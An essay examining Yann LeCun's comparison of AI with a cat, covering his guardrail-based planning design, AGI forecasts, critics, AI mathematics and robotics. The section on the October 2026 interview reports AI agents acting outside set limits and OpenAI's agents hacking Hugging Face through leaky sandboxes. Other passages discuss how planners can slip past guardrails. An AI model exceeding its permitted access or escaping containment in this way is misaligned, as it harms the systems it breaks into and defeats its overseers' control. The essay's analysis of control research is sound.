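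LeCun's own work is awkward for the analogy too. His 2022 plan is surely at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a cat, and he has been explaining for years how to keep such a system under control. He calls the approach objective-driven AI. The system acts only by planning, and it accepts a plan only if the predicted results satisfy the objectives that people have given it. One objective is the task. Others are guardrails, which engineers build in and users cannot remove. One way to write this is that the planner looks for the actions a(1), …, a(T) that minimize

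C(s(T)) + Σₜ Σᵢ Gᵢ(s(t), a(t)),

where the world model predicts each state s(t), C measures how far the final state is from completing the task, and each guardrail Gᵢ is zero for a safe step and very large for an unsafe one. Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a knife to the sink. A guardrail could penalize fast arm movements whenever a person is within reach, and the planner would then choose a slower route, however its owner had worded the request.

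Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a February 2025 talk in Paris in which LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with LLMs, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes bad answers less likely, mainly for requests similar to those used in training, so an unusual request may still produce one. A guardrail, by contrast, applies to every plan before the system acts. CoinGeek reports that LeCun wanted to encode "moral character" in machines, to govern them as law and morality govern people.

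But a guardrail can only penalize what the world model predicts. LeWorldModel's representations contained little information about which way the robot's gripper was turned, so a guardrail could hardly have checked where a knife was pointing. Deception and coercion are also harder to measure than distance from a person, and a planner that searches thousands of possible plans is likely to find harmful ones that satisfy every written rule.

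Researchers can study these problems now, in simulation, with models as small as LeWorldModel. LeCun regards this work as an ordinary part of designing the machines. His disagreement with Leike is therefore partly about which machines to work on. If LeCun is right that LLMs will never be smarter than people, research on controlling superhuman LLMs is wasted, while research on guardrails for planners is not.

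### How much time there would be

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with LeCun's comparison. In July 2024 he told Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, that AI was "still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system", according to *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat* in Tom's Hardware. The qualifier "as a general system" matters because an AI could lack a cat's general intelligence and still beat people at particular tasks.

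Hassabis did not conclude that the danger was remote. Bove (2023) had already placed him among those who expected AGI sooner rather than later. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (May 2026), he says that AGI could arrive in four years or less and that society has only a few years left to prepare. The following month, in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up with them. If AI can go from below cat level to human level in about six years, waiting for cat-level AI before starting work on control would use up much of the time available.

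LeCun replies that there will be no sudden jump. In a March 2024 interview with Fridman, discussed by the software company Lokad, he said that the arrival of AGI is "not going to be an event". Griffin also reports his view that human-level AI will come through many small changes. This is a reasonable answer to people who imagine a machine becoming superhuman overnight, but a weaker one to Hassabis, because many small changes can still fit into a few years. To answer Hassabis, LeCun needs the process to be slow, and his forecasts do predict that.

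| Date | Forecasts he was answering | LeCun's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Warnings of extinction, with no date | AI will surpass people, but years or decades from now |
| December 2023 | Jensen Huang of Nvidia: AI "fairly competitive" with people in under five years | Cat-level or dog-level AI, years before human-level AI |
| April 2024 | Elon Musk: AGI by the end of 2025; the AI researcher Ben Goertzel: in three years; Huang: within five | Human-level AI is certain to come, but not soon and not in 2025 |
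| October 2024 | Altman: AGI within "a few thousand days"; Musk: possibly by 2026 | Could easily take decades |

PetaPixel's *Text-Based AI Won't Result in Human-Like Intelligence, Meta Exec Says* (2023) covers the December remarks. In OODA Loop's fuller extract, LeCun suggests that Huang has a reason to be optimistic because Nvidia sells the chips that everyone pursuing AGI must buy: "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons." The three forecasts in the April row come from The Next Web (2024), which also quotes LeCun's objection that there is "no such thing as AGI" because human intelligence isn't general either.

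Musk's date of 2025 was wrong, and LeCun was right to reject it. Altman's forecast, made in September 2024, is still open, since two to three thousand days from then ends between early 2030 and late 2032. LeCun's forecasts are harder to score because he says AI will match animals before people but gives no year for cat-level AI, and "could easily take decades" does not exclude a shorter wait.

### The October 2026 interview

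During 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits people had set for them, and in July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about these incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published in Fortune on 1 October. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

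He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, and that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had also held OpenAI's management responsible for the hack.

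LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but this argument differs from the one about the cat. In 2024 he said AI was too limited to be a hazard. Now he was saying AI had caused trouble because people had contained it badly, which means a system he ranks below a cat can break into another company's computers. A break-in is still far from extinction, but a sandbox is a way of controlling AI, and if companies can't yet build a reliable one, research on control is not premature.

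His remark that the agents did as they were asked is not very comforting either. If he meant that they had a goal and took whatever route was open to them, he was describing one of safety researchers' main worries. In an April lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he had pointed to a related weakness, saying that AI agents cannot predict the outcomes of their own actions. An agent with that weakness is unlikely to take over the world, but giving it unsupervised access to the internet would be risky.

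Much of the Fortune interview was about other people's motives. LeCun called effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety, "super toxic", and said it made its followers in AI companies paranoid. He said Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to keep his distance from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation aligned with the movement, but was "totally into it". He also called Amodei "completely deluded". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). LeCun added that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, they terrify the public and produce "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

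In May he had given a different account of why executives make alarming predictions. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling people not to listen to chief executives who warn of mass job losses, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products look powerful. He also said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. Their distress is a good reason to take care when talking to teenagers, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. LeCun has a vested interest too, since his own company is developing the alternative to LLMs. And if talk of extinction is the worst marketing imaginable, executives are unlikely to be using it to sell more AI. When LeCun later called Amodei deluded, he at least granted that Amodei believes what he says.

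## 2024 to 2026: mockery, and the claim as AI improved

LeCun often trades insults, and his cat comparison was easy to joke about. Fudzilla's *A.I. is dumber than a cat, claims Meta man* (2024) appeared four days after the Wall Street Journal profile, with the line "Cat says Meta Man is dumber than AI" under its headline.

Readers of the technology forum Slashdot had begun joking about the profile the day before, mostly at the expense of AI, people or cats. One warned that if AI ever gets as smart as a cat "we are all doomed", because cats have been trying to kill us for centuries. Another invited anyone who thought cats harmless to walk the African savanna unarmed. That joke raises a real objection, because a lion is dangerous even though it would do badly on exams.

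The harsher comments were about LeCun's manners. A reader called JoshuaZ complained that LeCun mostly responded to other accomplished researchers with "condescension and incivility", and someone replied that it is polite to ignore old professors when they go senile. LeCun's main defender in the thread called generative AI "fancy autocomplete", useful to scammers but too full of errors to replace a worker in any job worth paying for. LeCun might not want that defence now, since he says LLMs have a market and work well for writing code.

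Philosophers on Leiter Reports took the comparison seriously enough to try to refute it. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, was probably smarter than a cat, because it was probably smarter than he was and he was smarter than a cat. The argument works only if "smarter" refers to the same ability both times. Kirk-Giannini was thinking of strategy games, in which GPT-4o could probably beat him, while LeCun is thinking of tasks like leaping onto a shelf, which a cat could do better than Kirk-Giannini or GPT-4o.

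Siddharth Muthukrishnan preferred to drop the word "intelligence" and list what cats and language models can do. ChatGPT translates, writes code and suggests diagnoses, while a cat lands on its feet, stalks birds and crosses a cluttered room. The cat also needs far less energy and training data. Justin Fisher found the comparison "laughably out of place" and pointed out that Google Maps is better than any cat at finding a route from New York to Los Angeles.

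A contributor more sympathetic to LeCun answered that a cat is the more general agent, because it has perception, motives and behaviour of its own, while LLMs are "language savants". The same person repeated LeCun's reassurance that an LLM will "sit there idle forever" if nobody prompts it. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2024, but it is less reassuring about agents, which can do a great deal on one instruction, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

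Liberman (2026) pointed out in the Language Log post *LLMs, cats, and fig trees* that a June 2026 episode of the webcomic Questionable Content also followed LeCun's comparison. A reader of the blog disagreed with LeCun, saying that the number of synapses matters less than the fact that cats train on the real world and LLMs on what people have written. LeCun has been saying the same thing since 2022, so the reader evidently knew his comparison but not the argument behind it.

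### Did LeCun move the goalposts?

A more serious complaint is that when LLMs do something LeCun said they never would, he names something harder. Analemma_, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News writing in about 2025, thought LeCun had become so attached to opposing both Silicon Valley's hype and the AI doomers that he cared more about scoring points than about being right. LeCun's changes of mind didn't impress Analemma_, who wrote that "he has admitted to individual mistakes, but not to the systemic issues" that produced them.

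The clearest of these changes is from 2026. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as saying that LLMs work very well in coding and mathematics, because there "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". For everyday common sense and planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there". The interview is friendly, and Gamble describes AMI Labs as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta.

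On 4 July 2026 LeCun wrote in a post that there are no robots "nearly as smart as a house cat". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he gave a longer list of what is missing a few days later, at the RAISE Summit in Paris.

| Date | What LeCun granted | What he said was missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Self-supervised learning works very well for text | A cat's common sense and intuitive physics |
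| June 2023 | AI can pass the bar exam | Loading a dishwasher; a dog's intelligence |
| February 2024 | LLMs may one day be more useful than a search engine | Invention; reasoning as good as a cat's |
| October 2024 | AI is very useful to Meta, for example in translation | Reasoning, planning, lasting memory, a model of the physical world |
| 2026, to Gamble | LLMs work well in coding and mathematics | Everyday common sense; planning; predicting the results of actions |
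| July 2026 | LLMs pass exams, write emails and summarise text | Level 5 self-driving cars; domestic robots; a house cat's abilities |

Most of the right-hand column has hardly changed. LeCun has argued since 2022 that text leaves out the physical world and that a machine must learn to predict that world before it can match an animal. In a May 2025 interview transcribed on Language Log, he said that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, and he told Gamble much the same a year later.

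LeCun has kept his original standard for comparing LLMs with cats, but his position on reasoning has changed. He conceded in 2022 that reasoning is not a cat's strength, ranked cats above LLMs at it in 2024, and by 2026 accepted that LLMs do well in two fields that consist largely of reasoning. He has thus mostly dropped the second standard he added in 2024.

LeCun has not quite settled on a new position. In the same interview with Gamble, he said that reasoning is a kind of search and that LLMs cannot search for an answer. He called chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, a "very, very inefficient" way of making a text predictor approach reasoning. If that is right, LLMs should be poor at long proofs, but he had just named mathematics as one of the two things they are good at.

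LeCun can reasonably keep his main belief when a prediction fails if the prediction did not follow from that belief. Some of his failed predictions did follow from it, such as the one about the object on the table, which he based on the belief that text leaves such things out. When chatbots answered correctly, he should have become less sure of that belief. His failure to foresee how well LLMs would do in mathematics is less damaging. In 2022 he already said that prediction works for text because a dictionary is finite, and mathematical notation is also made of discrete symbols. But he applied this explanation to mathematics only after the models had become good at it.

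### Mathematics in 2026

In February 2024, LeCun said that LLMs "can't really invent anything, at least today". He was talking about recipes for weapons, and he limited the claim to the models of the time. But his reason, that the models train on public data, would also apply to later LLMs, so the mathematics of 2026 is a fair test of that reasoning.

De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May. They write that OpenAI then solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September and answered hundreds of other open questions in October.

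On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes below X differs from a smooth estimate by no more than roughly √X. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

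In a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said that he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a much simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". In an example for specialists, he explained that an older proof of an analogous result relies on multiplicity, which means that one solution of an equation can count several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X.

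Gary Marcus, whose old prompts Scott Alexander had used to test GPT-3, is as sceptical of LLMs as LeCun is. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but objected that many people were giving AI all the credit. Euronews (2026), for example, ran the headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem*. Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He may well be right, but an AI that needs guidance can still invent things.

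The proof is also hard to explain as memorization. One contributor to the Leiter Reports thread had noted that researchers normally rule out memorization by testing a model on data they held back from its training. An open problem is an unusually strict version of that test, because nobody has the answer. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof ought to give people insight and that these proofs have not. This is a reasonable complaint about the result's value to mathematicians, but it does not support LeCun's claim about invention, since a proof can be new without giving people insight.

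The Lean code also bears on an older argument of LeCun's, which a Hacker News user, vessenes, in *Ask HN*, summarised in 2025. An LLM writes one token at a time, so small errors accumulate and nothing in the method removes them. In its simplest form, if each step has a probability e of going wrong and no mistake can be undone, the chance that an answer of n steps is right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If one step in a thousand is wrong on average, a 1,000-step answer comes out right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Even with an average of one error per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct.

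If a checker lets the model retry each rejected step, a step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so a proof of n steps takes n/p. The work then grows in proportion to the proof's length, and errors no longer multiply. LeCun's formula is correct for a system that never revises its steps. He could fairly say that trying steps and discarding the bad ones is the kind of search he has in mind, but that would mean LLMs can take part in such a search, contrary to what he told Gamble.

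Hardly anyone else expected the result. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in 2035, and in July its forecast was still in the 2040s.

Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving and urged people not to hand over control to it. LeCun, his former colleague, joked that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). This is a decent objection to Wang's choice of word if superintelligence means being better than people at almost everything. It doesn't settle whether LeCun was wrong about invention, and Wang's advice about control could make sense even for a system that cannot drive.

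At the end of November, IT之家 was still reporting LeCun's view that text alone cannot produce human-level AI, alongside a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy argues that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI needs to build physical intuition in simulated worlds before it derives formulas or writes code. His argument is hard to defend for pure mathematics after the Riemann proof, though it may still be true of physics.

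Another explanation for LLMs' success in code and mathematics is that a computer can check the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". LeCun's explanation and Yudkowsky's lead to different predictions about robots in simulators, where the tasks are physical but a computer can score every attempt. Systems built on LLMs should become good at such tasks fairly soon if checking is what matters, but should keep struggling if LeCun is right about symbols.

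### Cars

The claim that AI cannot drive needs some qualification. On the car industry's scale, a Level 4 car drives itself without human help in the places and conditions its makers have approved, and a Level 5 car does so anywhere a person could drive. Waymo's taxis have carried passengers with nobody at the wheel for years, so AI does drive at Level 4. LeCun specified Level 5 in Paris, but not in his joke in November.

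LeCun's 2022 argument was about speed of learning. Driverless taxis do not refute it, because they depend on far more practice than the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive, as well as on detailed maps and expensive sensors. They are also weak evidence about language models, because the systems that prove theorems and drive taxis are usually separate products.

Since 2022, LeCun has mixed tests for cats, ten-year-olds and teenagers, which makes it hard to tell what would satisfy him. A machine could match a cat at everything a cat does and still fail most of the tests on his list, since a cat cannot drive or load a dishwasher either.

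### Robots and simulated bodies

The July 2026 post about robots is the most defensible form of LeCun's claim, because it concerns bodies in the physical world, where he has always said the gap is. It also covers all robots, including those that use his own methods. Robot arms controlled by V-JEPA 2 often failed to grasp a box, so the lack of cat-level robots counts against both LLMs and JEPA, at least in JEPA's present state.

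Most developers now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. Many of these start from an LLM that can process images. When one of them drops a cup, LeCun's explanation would be that the model cannot predict what its movements will do, but there are several other possible causes. The gripper may be too stiff or too slippery, or the hand may block the camera's view of the cup as it makes contact. A robot trained in simulation may have learned slightly wrong values for friction and weight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of more than 300 pages by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats hands, touch sensors, training data and the transfer from simulation to reality as separate problems, and also covers hardware that drifts out of adjustment with use.

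Training data is a particular difficulty because the internet has far less recorded robot movement than text. Gamble explains that the best recordings come from people operating robots by remote control, so their number depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours its operators can work. The company Generalist has instead gathered roughly 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wear while doing everyday tasks. That is about 31 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. If a robot with that much experience still handles a kitchen worse than a small child, a shortage of hours can't be the reason, although the recordings may lack something a child gets, such as a sense of touch.

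A model trained on one robot arm also usually needs a good deal of adaptation before it works on a different one, because it has learned how that arm should move and rather little about what happens to the objects it handles. Cats learn with only one body too, so poor transfer between bodies does not by itself show a poor grasp of physics. LeCun proposes that a model learn from video how objects behave and then be calibrated to whichever body is available. Gamble finds this promising but does not report any robot that has shown it to work better.

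Remote control can help distinguish some of these causes. Suppose a person in another room sees only what the robot's cameras show and moves the same gripper. If the person can put the cups away and the model cannot, the hands and cameras are good enough, and the fault lies in what the model has learned. If the person also fails, the experiment reveals little about the model's understanding. People already collect training data by remote control, so robot bodies must be adequate for at least the tasks in those recordings.

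Another way is to give the model a simulated body. In October 2024 Mecattaf and colleagues did this in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*. They let LLMs that accept images control an agent in Animal-AI, a virtual laboratory that recreates experiments from animal psychology. The tasks included judging distances, keeping track of food that had gone out of sight and using simple tools. The models could do some of them with no special training, but children did better. Hardware can't explain that result, but the models may have lost points because they weren't used to steering a body by written commands. The LLMs in the study are now two years old, and the same tests on current ones would be much better evidence about LeCun's claim than the Riemann proof.
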